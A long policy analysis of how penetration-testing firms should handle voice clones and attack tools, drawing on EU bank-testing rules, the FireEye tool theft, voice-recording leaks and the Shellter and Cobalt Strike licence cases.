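In exceptional circumstances, a bank can hire testers who do not meet every condition on experience, references, insurance and independence, as long as it takes other precautions and records them. The authority can still object. The exception does not cover the European Commission's list of banned acts or its rules on cleaning up after a test, so passwords must still be deleted even when good testers are scarce.

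The bank has the legal duty to enforce these conditions. The bank also receives the attestation, so a testing firm does not get a licence to hold attack tools, and nobody inspects what the firm keeps from its work for other clients.

### Limits on methods and duties to delete

| Subject | European Commission's delegated regulation | ECB's framework and guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Counts as "sensitive information" if its misuse could harm the bank and its "ecosystem" | The attack plan must explain how the testers protect the privacy of "involved parties" |
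| Social engineering | Part of the test, within "ethical boundaries" that the plan must set | Telephone, email and in-person ruses may feature, after legal analysis |
| Banned acts | Unauthorised destruction of equipment, uncontrolled changes to systems or information, deliberate disruption of critical functions, unauthorised attacks outside the scope, and unauthorised disclosure of results | Also blackmail, and threatening or bribing employees |
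| Restoration | Shut down remote-control channels, remove malware and backdoors, use kill switches, and plan for backups that contain test software | The same steps, ideally after the joint replay |
| Deletion | Securely delete compromised passwords and keys, and securely dispose of other data from the test | Destroy sensitive information after the test, and clear the bank's sensitive material from testers' machines once the final reports are complete |
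| Reuse | No separate rule beyond the ban on unauthorised disclosure | No use of information from the test in work for others |

These rules are stricter than the standards that testers follow elsewhere, though several leave the hard decisions to the people running the test. For example, the testers propose the "ethical boundaries" for social engineering, which the European Commission does not define, and the control team and the authority can accept or change them. An authority could require a person's written agreement before a test uses a clone of their voice, or it could approve a plan without that requirement.

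The ECB's privacy requirement is the closest the documents come to protecting an impersonated person. It appears in the framework and in the *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025), but not in the Commission's binding list of what the plan must contain. It carries more weight for significant banks, because the ECB adopted TIBER-EU for their tests in November 2025. Neither the framework nor the guidance defines "involved parties". An employee whose voice the testers clone has a good claim to be one, but a bank could read the phrase as covering only the people the testers contact.

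#### Whether a voice clone has to go

A voice clone does not fit easily into the deletion rules. The delegated regulation covers data that the testers collected, which clearly includes a recording of the finance director, but the testers made the clone themselves and might call it a tool. It is better read as sensitive information, because the definition includes anything that someone could readily use to attack the bank's systems, and an attacker could use the clone to get a password reset.

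The definition still mainly concerns harm to the bank. Someone could also use the finance director's voice clone to deceive her relatives or her personal bank, but neither risk would make the clone sensitive under these rules. The retention limits in data protection law address much of this gap.

The Commission does not set a number of days for deleting a voice clone, and the joint replay tends to delay deletion. Under the ECB's preferred timing, testers who cloned a voice at the start of the shortest permitted attack phase could still have the clone 22 weeks later, and longer if they waited for the final reports. They rarely need it for that long. The replay requires a log of the call and perhaps a recording, but not the ability to generate new speech in the cloned voice. A sensible plan would have the testers destroy the clone after the last call and keep the log for the replay.

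The rules are also weak on proof of deletion. The European Commission requires the control team to keep records showing that the testers met the conditions on qualifications, insurance and independence, but it does not require records of deletion. The attestation does not have to mention deletion either. The ECB wants contracts to include terms on data destruction, so a bank can demand a certificate of deletion, but the authority can attest to a test without seeing one.

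The rules are more lenient about the testers' own software. Testers must remove it from the bank's systems, but neither the Commission nor the ECB tells them to destroy their own copies. The ECB even recommends judging a firm partly on its research and its ability to develop exploits and custom malware.

### Consent from the person whose voice the testers use

The delegated regulation does not require an impersonated person's consent or mention voice models. The same is true of the main text of the ECB's framework and of its guidance on choosing testers and planning attacks. The ECB does discuss consent for telephone ruses and the collection of employees' passwords. It expects testers to do both under a contract and with the "full consent of the respective entity", which it thinks will mitigate many of the legal concerns. This is client authorisation, which has the same limits at a bank as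 at a manufacturer. The ECB also tells banks to get a thorough legal analysis and forbids illegal and unethical acts, so it does not treat the bank's consent as enough in every case.

The secrecy rules make it harder to ask staff for permission to clone their voices, but they do not prevent it. The European Commission accepts that staff outside the control team may learn of a test if there are cogent reasons and the test managers agree beforehand. Getting permission to clone a voice should count as a cogent reason. A bank could also collect agreements from senior employees before it is notified of a test.

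An even simpler solution is to use the voice of a control team member who agrees to it. Members of the control team are senior enough for staff to take their calls seriously, and they already know about the test, so nobody else has to be told. If a suspicious help-desk agent rings the real person to check, the call reaches someone whose job is to keep the incident from escalating.

If nobody suitable agrees to have their voice cloned, the bank may be able to give the testers a leg-up, which is information or access that a determined attacker could have obtained. The ECB allows this because testers work within moral, ethical and legal limits that real attackers ignore. If the finance director refuses, for example, the control team could supply the password that the call was meant to obtain. The testers could then continue, although the call itself would go untested. The formal rules allow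 a leg-up only when testers cannot advance on their own and have no reasonable alternative, so the plan should provide for a refusal in advance.

Her agreement would not remove the EU's duty to disclose deepfakes, and the delegated regulation probably doesn't either. The regulation requires secrecy and allows for social engineering, but it does not specify when testers may use an undisclosed deepfake or how they must protect the people affected. A bank that wants to use a cloned voice in a covert test should ask its authority about this while the plan is still a draft.

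### How much of this other firms could copy

The manufacturer in the earlier example would never have to undergo a DORA test, and neither would most companies whose help desks receive cloned-voice calls. The ECB says that an organisation of any size or sector can use its framework, but the cost is a serious deterrent. The ECB attributes the usual three-year interval between tests to the resources and expense involved, even for the large institutions required to run them. A company that wants to know whether its help desk calls executives back cannot justify a year of preparation, intelligence work and joint reviews.

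The conditions on testers are also hard to apply to other tests. Requiring five references and years of experience helps keep incompetent firms away from payment systems, but it would exclude new companies from small jobs where much less can go wrong. Experience in breaking into banks does not show that a firm handles voice recordings carefully, so a client commissioning a voice-cloning test would learn more by asking where the firm stores its clones and who can copy them.

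Other parts of the rules would be easy to extend to voice clones. The ECB has testers give the control team a list of their web domains, email addresses and file fingerprints before the attack, so that the bank can tell the test from a real intrusion. A testing firm could add each voice clone and its storage locations to this list, and the client could check the list again at the end of the test. The firm could also apply the kill switch to voices by setting any vendor-hosted clone to expire on the last day of the test.

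Outside approval is the hardest part of the bank rules for an ordinary company to reproduce, because it has no test manager from a public authority. It could let its data protection officer or an outside lawyer reject scenarios instead. That person would be less independent than a supervisor but could still insist on a signed consent form. The reviewer would have authority over only that one test, so nobody would review the testing firm's other voice clones, scripts and attack software, as is also the case when the client is a bank.

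## FireEye's stolen tools and the question of what to keep

A testing firm builds its attack software over years, and even the European rules for banks let it keep copies after a test. FireEye, the American security company that owned Mandiant at the time, had been testing customers' defences for more than 15 years when it announced on 8 December 2020 that an intruder had stolen its red team's tools. FireEye could limit the damage by publishing ways to recognise the tools. A firm that lost voice clones would have no comparable remedy, so firms have a reason to keep fewer of them.

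### What the intruder took

FireEye (2020) described stolen tools ranging from simple scripts that automate reconnaissance to whole attack frameworks similar to Cobalt Strike and Metasploit, two toolkits that many testers use. FireEye's staff had written some of the tools and altered some public ones to get past basic security software. Many of the stolen tools were already available to anyone, and FireEye distributed them in its free package, CommandoVM.

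According to FireEye, the tools contained no zero-day exploits and relied on methods that red teams worldwide already used. CISA's *Theft of FireEye Red Team Tools* (2020), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, agreed that they contained no zero-days but warned that they could still let someone take control of a target's systems. The agency may have relied on FireEye's account, but FireEye also published a list of known software flaws for users to fix, which outsiders could check.

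FireEye discovered the intrusion through a routine alert. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, told Congress that in late November an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. People often do this when they buy a new phone, but FireEye checked and found that the employee had not registered it. More than 100 staff then investigated almost around the clock. They found an intruder who targeted specific information and people, and used methods that hinder forensic examination.

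To find out how the intruder got in, the investigators took apart their copy of Orion, business software made by SolarWinds, and found malicious code in its updates. That code exposed thousands of other organisations too. FireEye's loss therefore seems to have begun with a supplier's product, and a testing firm cannot prevent such a breach just by training its consultants to be careful.

The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Russia with Sweeping New Sanctions Authority* (April 2021) blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, for stealing red-team tools from an American security company. It did not name the company, but the description fits FireEye.

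There is little evidence that anyone misused the tools. CISA had received no reports of misuse when FireEye announced the theft, and Mandia said in February 2021 that the company had seen none. The Treasury described what would happen "if" someone published the tools or attacked with them, which suggests officials knew of neither by April. No later public report appears to link an attack to the stolen copies. This does not prove that the SVR did not use them, because a spy service can use a tool quietly or borrow ideas from it. Many of the tools were public, so an investigator who found one on a victim's network could not easily tell whose copy it was.

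### Why publishing detection rules helped

A stolen attack tool is most useful while security software cannot recognise it. FireEye tried to end that advantage by publishing detection rules, more than 500 of them by February, according to Mandia. The rules came in several formats. YARA rules describe patterns of text or bytes inside a file, Snort rules describe suspicious network traffic, ClamAV signatures are for the free antivirus program of that name, and OpenIOC files list the traces that an attack leaves on a computer.

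Suppose the thief copies a stolen program onto a hospital's server. If the hospital's security software has the matching rule, it can find the pattern and block the program or raise an alarm. To evade the rule, the thief has to find out which feature it detects, rewrite that feature and test the program again. Fixing the flaws on FireEye's list also helps, because an exploit fails on a system that no longer has the flaw it targets, however well the thief disguises the code.

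FireEye did not know whether the thief would use the tools or publish them, and the rules were useful in either case. But the thief could also use the rules to work out what to change, and FireEye's own testers could no longer expect the same tools to go unnoticed. In the accompanying notes, FireEye separated the rules that should work with minimal tuning from those that each organisation would have to adapt.

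How much the detection rules contributed to the lack of known attacks is unclear. The security company Palo Alto Networks thought a sudden wave of attacks was unlikely anyway, because the thief was sophisticated and had not released the tools. The contents of the toolkit also mattered. Schneier (2020), in *FireEye Hacked*, compares the case with the earlier theft of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, which North Korea and Russia used in attacks that cost more than $10 billion. The agency builds weapons for its own purposes, while FireEye mostly imitated malware it had seen criminals and spies use. If FireEye had kept zero-day exploits, detection rules would have been much less effective.

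### Responding to a leaked voice clone

A YARA rule could recognise the file of a stolen voice clone if an investigator found it on a computer. But the help-desk agent only hears the clone over the phone, speaking a sentence it has never produced before, so her employer has no fixed pattern to block. The testing firm would have to combine several weaker measures.

The finance director can tell her relatives, her assistant and her bank to distrust any urgent call in her voice, and she can agree on a code word with the people closest to her, but she cannot reach everyone who knows her voice. The firm also has to warn her quickly, so it must know whose clones were in the stolen files. If its only list of clones was on the server that the intruder wiped, it may not know whom to call.

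**Changing verification procedures** is the most useful measure and the closest equivalent to fixing a software flaw. If the help desk calls the executive back on a number it already holds before resetting any password, a caller with a perfect voice clone will fail unless he can also answer that number. The change protects only the organisations that adopt it, but it works against clones from every source, so the company should make it without waiting for a leak.

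Software can look for signs that a voice is artificial, and the testing firm could help the software's developers by giving them samples of speech from the lost clone. Those samples may be of little use, though, if the thief also has the source recordings and trains another clone with a different system. The software also has to be running on the line the criminal calls, and telephone networks remove some of the detail it might rely on. A false alarm could lead an employee to believe that the real finance director is an impostor.

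Some products try to prevent voice cloning by adding noise to a recording before it is published. Risky Bulletin's *Voice cloning defenses still weak, can be bypassed* reports that attackers with the right tools can get around these protections. The added noise also would not help with a clean recording that the testers had already stored.

A cloning system can watermark all the speech it generates by adding an inaudible pattern. After a fraud, the watermark could show that the speech came from one firm's clone, which would give the victim evidence and might alert the firm to the leak. This works only if someone recorded the call and knows where to have it checked, and by then the money or password is usually gone. If the software adds the watermark in a separate step, a thief who has the model itself may be able to skip that step.

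One advantage of keeping a clone on a vendor's servers instead of in a file on a laptop is that the vendor can disable it. If a thief steals the password to the testing firm's account, closing the account and deleting the voice profile ends his access to that clone, but he can build another if he has already downloaded the source recordings.

### Whether a leaked clone adds any danger

FireEye did not believe the theft would greatly advance the thief's abilities, since so much of the material was already public. The same is largely true of a voice clone of an executive who gives public speeches, since stealing it saves a criminal only the few hours needed to make one.

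The risk is greater for people with few public recordings. In *V.O.I.C.E*, Sharma and Dudas (2026) classified the harms of synthetic voices using 569 recorded incidents, 2,221 Reddit discussions and reports from people in the United States. They treat how exposed a voice already is as one of the factors that change the risk. The help-desk manager who let NetSPI record him, for example, may have had no other clear recording in circulation.

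A thief would probably also get the rest of the engagement folder, and those files add different dangers:

- The call script shows which story worked, including details such as the supplier outage that made Mandiant's call believable.
- The target list gives direct numbers and shows who would recognise the voice. If the testers marked the results, it also shows who believed the call.
- Notes on internal procedures tell a caller what the help desk will ask and which answers it accepts.
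- Private recordings can contain facts as well as a voice. A meeting recording from the client might include unannounced results, names of colleagues and the way the finance director talks to them.

None of this material is publicly available. If the firm deletes the finance director's clone but keeps the rest of the folder, a thief can make a new clone from a public speech in an afternoon and follow the notes. Keeping only the clone would leave the thief with much less here, though not in the help-desk manager's case.

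Firms that consider voice clones harmless because they are easy to remake should lose little by deleting them. If the client orders another test next year, the testers can ask the finance director for her consent again and train a new model from the same speech. This takes only a few hours, and asking again gives her a chance to change her mind.

### Voice recordings that have already leaked

There appears to be no well-documented public case of a red team's voice clones leaking. But companies in other businesses have exposed stored voice recordings, and two of those cases are clearer than the one that attracted the most attention.

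That case is the breach at Mercor, a $10 billion start-up that recruits experts to help improve AI models for companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor was among thousands of companies affected by an attack on LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, and its samples included two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI.

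Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*, published by a law firm that is suing the company, divides the data into about 3 terabytes of video and identity documents, 939 gigabytes of source code and internal data, and 211 gigabytes of candidate records. Voices can be only part of this total of roughly four terabytes, mostly as the soundtrack of interview videos. Some later accounts, such as a blog post by the vendor Oravys, describe four terabytes of voice samples, but the lawsuits do not support that figure. Hausfeld's breakdown is also an allegation that relies on press reports.

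Mercor has confirmed that data was stolen, but not that it included voice recordings. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) states that an intruder had access to some systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded data. The public copy has a blank where each recipient's letter would list the kinds of data involved. Mercor (2026) said the breach affected sensitive information for "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, and reported no evidence of fraud. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* counted at least seven class actions by late April, with claims that the breach exposed interview recordings. Mercor denies the plaintiffs' allegations, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. If the Lapsus$ samples are genuine, the intruder got at least some recordings, but nobody outside the company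 can say how many.

Mercor's response also shows that the usual remedies for a data breach are poorly suited to stolen voice recordings. It emailed its experts about an incident in early April and sent detailed notices on 25 June, about 12 weeks after the intruder's access ended. It offered two years of free credit monitoring, which can reveal a loan application in someone's name but not a phone call made with a clone of their voice. A victim of such a call would struggle to trace the clone to a particular breach, so a lack of known fraud is weak evidence that nobody used the recordings.

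The leak at Hello Gym, a company that handles communications for fitness centres, is better documented because a researcher found the files himself. *Gym Communications Platform Exposed 1.6 Million Calls and Voicemails* (Fowler, 2025) describes 1,605,345 audio recordings in a database with no password or encryption. In one of them, a caller gave a name, a location and a password. Security Magazine's *1.6M Calls and Voicemails Exposed Online* (2025) dates the recordings from 2020 to 2025. A gym would rarely need a five-year-old voicemail, and many of the callers had probably never heard of the contractor that stored their messages.

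In March 2026, *Cybernews* researchers reported a similar mistake at Abceed, a Japanese app for learning English. Compare the Cloud's *Data leak and document security breach* explains that a wrongly configured storage account let anyone with the right web address open more than 46 million files, most of them private recordings of users practising their English. The company has since fixed the problem. Ordinary language learners are much less likely than executives to have published an hour of speech, so for many of them the app may have held the best available sample of their voice.

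### Reasons to keep material, and how long they last

Testing firms have good reasons to keep some of what they produce. The testers in Iowa needed to show what their client had asked for. A client may later accuse a firm of causing an outage, or discipline a help-desk agent who disputes the firm's account of the call. Clients also order retests, and firms cannot rebuild all their software for each job.

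These reasons apply to different files. A signed consent form, the rules of engagement and a call log can settle most disputes about what the testers did. If the dispute is about the caller's exact words, a recording or an agreed transcript is enough. A retest seldom needs the old clone either, unless the client wants to compare results before and after training, because a different clone might be more or less convincing than the first. In that case, the finance director could agree to let the firm keep the clone until a fixed retest date.

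The clone itself could be evidence in one kind of dispute. If a criminal imitates the finance director a year later, she may suspect the testing firm, which might want to compare its model with the fraudulent call. The comparison would probably be inconclusive, since two good clones of the same person should sound alike. That possibility is a poor reason to keep every clone, but a firm that already expects a lawsuit may have to preserve one and should get legal advice before deleting it.

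The reasons to delete grow stronger with time. As the client fixes the weaknesses the test found, the evidence loses its value, but the finance director's voice changes little, so a thief can use her clone for years. Data protection and biometric laws may also limit what the red team can keep. Outsiders are a danger, but so are customers who leak tools and employees who steal them.

| Material | Who might need it later | A reasonable end point |
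|---|---|---|
| Voice clone and source recordings | The testers, for an agreed retest | The last call, or the retest if the person has agreed to it |
| Recording of the deceived employee | The client and the employee, in a dispute | Acceptance of the report, with an anonymous transcript kept instead |
| Consent form, rules of engagement and call log | Everyone involved | The end of the period for legal claims |
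| Target list and notes on procedures | The client, for repairs | Handover to the client with the report |
| Stolen passwords | Nobody, once the client has changed them | As soon as the client confirms the change |
| Call script | The testers, on other jobs | None for a general template without names or internal details |
| Attack software | The testers, on other jobs | None, but the firm should regularly discard tools it no longer uses |

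### How the holding time determines the size of a leak

A firm can estimate how many clones a thief would find. The average number it holds equals the rate at which it makes them multiplied by the time it keeps each one:

stock = arrival rate × holding time

This is Little's law, which also gives the average number of customers in a shop from how often they arrive and how long they stay. The rate and the length of stay must use the same unit of time. For example, a firm that makes 120 clones a year and keeps each for 30 days holds 120 × 30/365, or about 10, on average. If it keeps each for three years, it holds 120 × 3, or 360. The larger stock takes three years to build up, so a new firm with a careless policy will look safe at first. Because the formula gives an average, a firm that does most of its tests in the autumn will hold more than that in November.

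A few exceptions can account for most of the clones a firm holds. Suppose the firm deletes nine clones in ten after 30 days but keeps the tenth for three years in case of a retest. At any time, it holds about 9 of the 108 clones it makes each year under the short limit, plus 36 exceptions, which accumulate at 12 a year. Four-fifths of its roughly 45 clones are therefore exceptions, even though its staff could truthfully say they nearly always delete clones within a month.

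Backups have a similar effect. If the firm deletes each clone after 30 days but its backups keep a copy for another 90, the real holding time is 120 days and the firm holds about 39 clones at a time. A policy should therefore define holding time as the time until the last copy is deleted.

The calculation assumes that the thief makes one copy and leaves. An intruder who goes unnoticed for six months also gets the 60 clones the firm makes in that time. He would take about 70 from the firm with the 30-day rule and 420 from the firm with the three-year rule. The shorter limit still helps a great deal, but the ratio between the two totals falls from 36 to 6, so quick deletion does not replace the kind of alert that exposed FireEye's intruder.

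The formula also weights every clone equally. Ten clones of technicians with no public recordings could do more harm than 50 clones of television presenters, so the firm should first delete the clones of people with the fewest public recordings.

### Deletion, client custody, encryption and separation

Of these methods, only deletion leaves nothing to steal. It cannot be undone, but that is a small drawback for a clone the firm can rebuild with the person's agreement.

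Moving the files to the client reduces what a thief can take in one break-in. If the 120 clones come equally from 40 clients, each client would receive three a year, instead of the testing firm holding all 120. The total number of clones stays the same, though, and some clients will protect them less well than a security company would. The finance director's employer would also have a working copy of her voice, which it might use for a training video or another test without asking her. Client custody works much better for reports, target lists and notes on procedures, which concern the client's own business, than for clones.

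Encryption protects the files on a lost laptop or a stolen backup disk. It does much less against an intruder who logs in as somebody with permission to open them, and FireEye's intruder had attached a phone to an employee's account. Encryption protects better if the people who can reach the file cannot also reach the key. The testers could keep a clone awaiting a retest while the client holds the key, so neither could use the clone alone. The clone would still be exposed during the retest, when the testers would have to decrypt it.

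Separating code from personal data lets the firm keep what it needs. Many cloning systems start with a general speech model and adapt it to one speaker. The testers can delete the part that imitates the finance director and keep the general model, their settings and the software that connects the model to a phone line. They can also keep a script if they replace "the VPN outage on Tuesday" with a note to look for a recent technical problem. Separation works best when testers put personal files in a folder for each engagement from the start, because a consultant who has to search old code for names and recordings will miss some.

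For most engagements, it makes sense for the red team to separate personal files from the rest at the start, encrypt them during the test, give the client its own information with the report, and delete the clone. Long-term encrypted storage should be limited to the few cases where someone can give a reason and an end date.

### Backups, vendors and proof of deletion

Firms can exclude clones from their automatic backups. They can rebuild a lost clone in a few hours, so it does not need the protection they give invoices or source code. If they cannot exclude it, they can encrypt each engagement with its own key and destroy every copy of the key when the engagement ends. The encrypted files may remain on old backup disks, but nobody should be able to read them. This works only if the clone was never backed up unencrypted.

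Vendors are harder to check because they may hold the voice profile, the uploaded recordings and the generated speech, and removing the profile from the customer's screen does not show what happened to the rest. The testing firm should ask about each of these, and about the vendor's backups, before it uploads anything. The firm can avoid this problem by running the cloning software on its own machines, but then it has to secure them. An intruder could also still get in through its other suppliers. Mercor's intruder got in through a widely used software library, and FireEye's apparently got in through a software update, though neither supplier's business was storing the stolen files.

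No certificate can prove that a file no longer exists anywhere. A consultant could have copied it to a memory stick, which might leave no record on the firm's servers. But the firm can provide evidence about the copies it knows of. The strongest record would start when the testers create the clone, list everywhere they put it, and show who deleted each copy and when. The client can send somebody to watch the deletion, as NIST's guidance for test data suggests, and can ask the testers to try generating speech from the vendor's old profile. If the attempt fails, the firm can no longer use the profile, although the vendor might still have the data.

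The firm can also keep a cryptographic hash of the clone, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Nobody can reconstruct the voice from the hash, but if a file turns up on a criminal's computer, investigators can calculate its hash and see whether the two match. Any change to the file produces a different hash, so this catches only exact copies. The list of names and hashes is sensitive too, because it shows whose voices the firm has cloned, and the firm should store it apart from the clones.

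Both the client and the impersonated person should receive the deletion record. The client mainly cares about the security of its systems and may lose interest once the report is finished. The impersonated finance director has more reason to notice that the record lists her laptop recording but not the copy on the vendor's server, and the firm would need to warn her if that copy leaked.

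## Leaked licences for Shellter and Cobalt Strike

FireEye's staff wrote or adapted many of their own tools, but testing firms also buy attack software, and the seller can use a licence to exert some control over who holds it. In 2025 a licensed customer of the Shellter Project leaked a new version of the company's software, and criminals were using it less than two weeks after its release. Criminals have abused pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, one of the toolkits FireEye compared its own to, for longer, and its owner has gone to court to suppress those copies.

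### How a paid-for copy reached criminals

Shellter helps red teams get their programs past a client's antivirus software. Without it, testers have to keep rewriting their tools as security companies learn to recognise them. According to *Taking SHELLTER*, a report by Elastic Security Labs, the research arm of a company that sells defensive software, the Shellter Project restricts where it sells, vets organisations that want to buy, and binds them to a licence agreement. It also offers a free version, which does less and is easier for security products to recognise.

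The Shellter Project said its vetting had prevented any such leak since it launched Shellter Pro Plus in February 2023. It released version 11.0 of another product, Shellter Elite, on 16 April 2025.

The earliest criminal sample that Elastic lists dates from 27 April, eleven days later, and delivered Lumma, a program that steals passwords and other data.

On 16 May, an X user posted a screenshot from a popular forum that showed an advertisement for Elite 11.0, with a third party to handle the transaction. The Lumma sample is older than the advertisement, so at least one group already had the software. Other groups soon used it too. Some sent YouTube creators fake sponsorship offers in the name of brands such as Udemy and Duolingo, with links to infected files, and some posted links under game-modding videos. Different people had submitted one of those files 126 times by the time Elastic published,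 though this figure doesn't measure the number of victims.

Elastic published its report on 2 July, according to CSO Online's *Discovery of compromised Shellter security tool raises disclosure debate*. Two days later the Shellter Project confirmed that a company that had recently bought Elite licences had leaked its copy. The public accounts don't establish how the copy leaked. SecurityWeek's *Legitimate Shellter Pen-Testing Tool Used in Malware Attacks* describes it as stolen from the customer, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Team Tool Developer Shellter Admits ‘Misuse’ by Adversaries* calls the customer malicious. Better vetting might catch a dishonest buyer but is much less likely to identify an honest company with a careless employee.

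### The expiry date that pointed to one copy

Each program that the criminals had packed with Shellter contained three dates: when the attack began, when the program would disarm itself, and when the Shellter licence expired. Elastic compared these dates in five samples. The start dates ran from 27 April to 27 May 2025, and each disarm date was exactly a year later. But all five samples had the same licence expiry, 19:17:24.055 on 17 April 2026.

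Elastic reasoned that if the Shellter Project generates a separate expiry time for each licence, a single copy had probably produced all five samples. But the Shellter Project could instead have given every copy of the new version the same expiry time, and only its records could show which was true. The company says the samples enabled it to confirm which customer was involved. If the licence lasted a year, it began on 17 April 2025, the day after the release, and criminals had the software within ten days.

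Elastic also used the licence's expiry date in a detection rule, so defenders could recognise programs made with this copy, though not with any other. The software skips its main functions after that date, so unless someone altered the leaked copy, its output should have stopped working in April 2026. With a three-month licence, it would have stopped in July 2025.

Tracing, however, took almost ten weeks from the first known misuse to the seller's confirmation, because a mark helps only once somebody finds a sample, recognises the product and sends the sample to the seller. A mark also doesn't show who misused the licence, and the customer may be the victim of a theft. A seller that finds a customer's mark in malware should therefore withhold updates immediately, but hear the customer's explanation before accusing it.

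### The quarrel over disclosure

The Shellter Project thanked Elastic for the samples but called its conduct "reckless and unprofessional". It said Elastic had known about the abuse for several months and had kept quiet so it could publish a surprise exposé. In the meantime, Shellter had nearly supplied the same customer with its next version, which was better at avoiding detection, including by Elastic's products. Only a delay for unrelated personal reasons had prevented this.

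In reply, Elastic told The Hacker News (2025) that it had noticed potentially suspicious activity on 18 June and published within two weeks of determining that Shellter was involved. It argued that fast publication helps defenders respond. The accusation of months of silence seems to rest on the late-April date in Elastic's report, but Elastic told CSO Online that this date came from metadata in files it obtained in June. The report also dates the discovery to mid-June so, on the available evidence, Elastic kept quiet for about two weeks.

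On 10 July the Shellter Project took a milder position, saying that it did not object to publication but that Elastic "could have informed us earlier".

Robert Beggs, who runs the Canadian incident-response firm Digital Defence and uses Shellter's products, told CSO Online that Elastic had no such duty. He saw no reason why Elastic, whose business is to detect tools like Shellter, should help the maker of one. He compared the case to a product that bypasses Microsoft Defender, where Microsoft takes responsibility for finding and fixing the failure. The comparison is weak in one respect, because Microsoft can repair Defender by studying the attack, while the Shellter Project needed a sample to work out whose copy had leaked. But Beggs has a point that companies should look after their own products. The forum advertisement was public on 16 May, so a seller that regularly searched for its product's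 name could have started investigating more than a month before Elastic noticed anything.

The customs for reporting software flaws do not settle the argument. The Open Web Application Security Project, which publishes guidance for developers, prefers researchers to report a flaw privately first, and Elastic asks the same of people who find flaws in its own products. They do so because publishing a flaw can show attackers a way in before users can close it. The leak posed no such danger to Shellter's customers. It endangered the people receiving the malware, who needed protection as soon as possible.

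#### What a duty to notify would have changed

If Elastic had been required to warn the Shellter Project before publishing, it could not have done so before 18 June. By then criminals had been using the software for more than seven weeks, and no warning could have recalled their copies. But with a warning, the Shellter Project could have identified the customer sooner, asked how the copy got out, and withheld the next version deliberately instead of by luck.

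A long notice period would also have had a drawback. The Shellter Project sells software for getting past products like Elastic's, and Elastic expected it to change that software in response to the report. If the Shellter Project had received the full analysis weeks in advance, it could have made those changes before defenders benefited from the research.

A narrower duty would avoid most of this conflict. A defender that recognises a commercial tool in malware could send the seller the licence data immediately, keep its detection methods private, and publish when it is ready. The Shellter Project could have used the licence's expiry date to work out which customer to investigate, without learning much about how Elastic detects Shellter. The defender should be free to skip the warning if it suspects the seller of involvement.

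The licence should impose a stricter duty on the customer to report a lost or stolen copy at once, because the customer may be the first to know and has no competing interest in publishing research.

### Cobalt Strike after the 2023 court order

Cobalt Strike lets testers imitate an intruder who controls computers inside a network. It dates from 2012, and the security company Fortra bought it in 2020. Criminals mostly use older versions with cracked licence controls. According to Microsoft, attackers used one in 2021 against Ireland's Health Service Executive, hijacking more than 80% of its IT system. Microsoft also estimates that hackers used such copies to try to infect about 1.5 million devices in two years.

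In March 2023, a federal court in New York let Microsoft, Fortra and a healthcare group for sharing security warnings, the Health Information Sharing and Analysis Center (Health-ISAC), act against the servers behind these attacks. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) describes this as a change of method. Its lawyers and investigators had previously targeted the control systems of particular malware families, but this time they worked with the toolmaker, Fortra, to remove illegal copies of its product.

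The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* reports that the three organisations could notify internet providers and national response teams, which helped take servers offline. Taking a server offline cuts the criminal's connection to the infected computers, but the pirated software stays on the criminal's own machine and can be used again with another rented server.

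Police used the same approach on a larger scale in Operation Morpheus, led by Britain's National Crime Agency. The main action ran from 24 to 28 June 2024, according to Fortra's *Europol Coordinates Global Action Against Criminal Abuse of Cobalt Strike* (2024). The National Crime Agency counted 690 instances of malicious Cobalt Strike software at 129 internet providers in 27 countries. By the end of the week, 593 of those instances (86%) were offline.

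#### How far unauthorised use has fallen

In early 2025, Fortra reported that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80% in two years. It said the average time from detecting a server to taking it down was now less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. Fortra has an interest in reporting good news about its product, but it also knows its customers, which should help it tell pirated copies from licensed ones.

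Outside counts show a smaller fall. The *2026 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) by Bridewell, a British security company, gives 3,944 Cobalt Strike servers in 2025, down at least 34% from more than 6,000 the year before. But the report elsewhere gives the 2025 figure as more than 6,000 internet addresses, so the size of the fall is doubtful. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) found only a "slight decline" in detections. Cobalt Strike's share of the offensive-tool servers that Recorded Future identified fell from about two-thirds to just over half, partly because the company had begun tracking more tools.

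These figures don't necessarily contradict Fortra's. They compare 2024 with 2025, whereas Fortra's two years ended in early 2025, and Recorded Future's count includes servers that red teams use lawfully. Address counts can also overstate the number of machines. Censys' *Recap of a Suspicious Surge in Cobalt Strike* describes a burst of new Cobalt Strike servers in December 2025, with 407 on one network in one day. Censys concluded that only three or four physical machines were probably behind hundreds of addresses. Unauthorised use has probably fallen a good deal since 2023, but the 80% figure is Fortra's own, and no outside count confirms it.

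Criminals may have moved to other tools instead of giving up, but Bridewell's figures show little change in the number of servers running Sliver, a free alternative, which went from roughly 2,250 to 2,381. Sliver's share of the offensive-tool servers Bridewell tracked rose from about 15% to 23%, mostly because the total fell from more than 15,000 to 10,272 over the same period.

What the courts can do depends on where the servers and domains are. Fortra told Cybersecurity Dive that the 200 or more web domains it had helped seize were "generally under U.S. jurisdiction". Bridewell found 42% of Cobalt Strike servers in China, where an American court order has little effect.

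### What a licence could control in voice cloning

A seller can vet its customers, limit what they do with the product, mark each copy, revoke access and trace a leak. How well each control works depends largely on whether the software runs on the tester's machine or the seller's.

| Control | Voice-cloning software on the tester's machine | Hosted voice service |
|---|---|---|
| Vet | The seller checks the firm before delivery and at renewal | The vendor can also react to how the firm uses the service |
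| Limit | An expiry date or a cap on the number of voices, which a skilled user may remove | The vendor's servers enforce the limits |
| Mark | A licence number in every clone and in the speech it generates, which a skilled user may strip out | The vendor marks the speech before the customer receives it |
| Revoke | The seller withholds updates, but the existing copy works until it expires | The vendor closes the account, though downloaded speech remains |
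| Trace | Somebody has to find the clone or record a call | Logs can link a voice to an account and a time |

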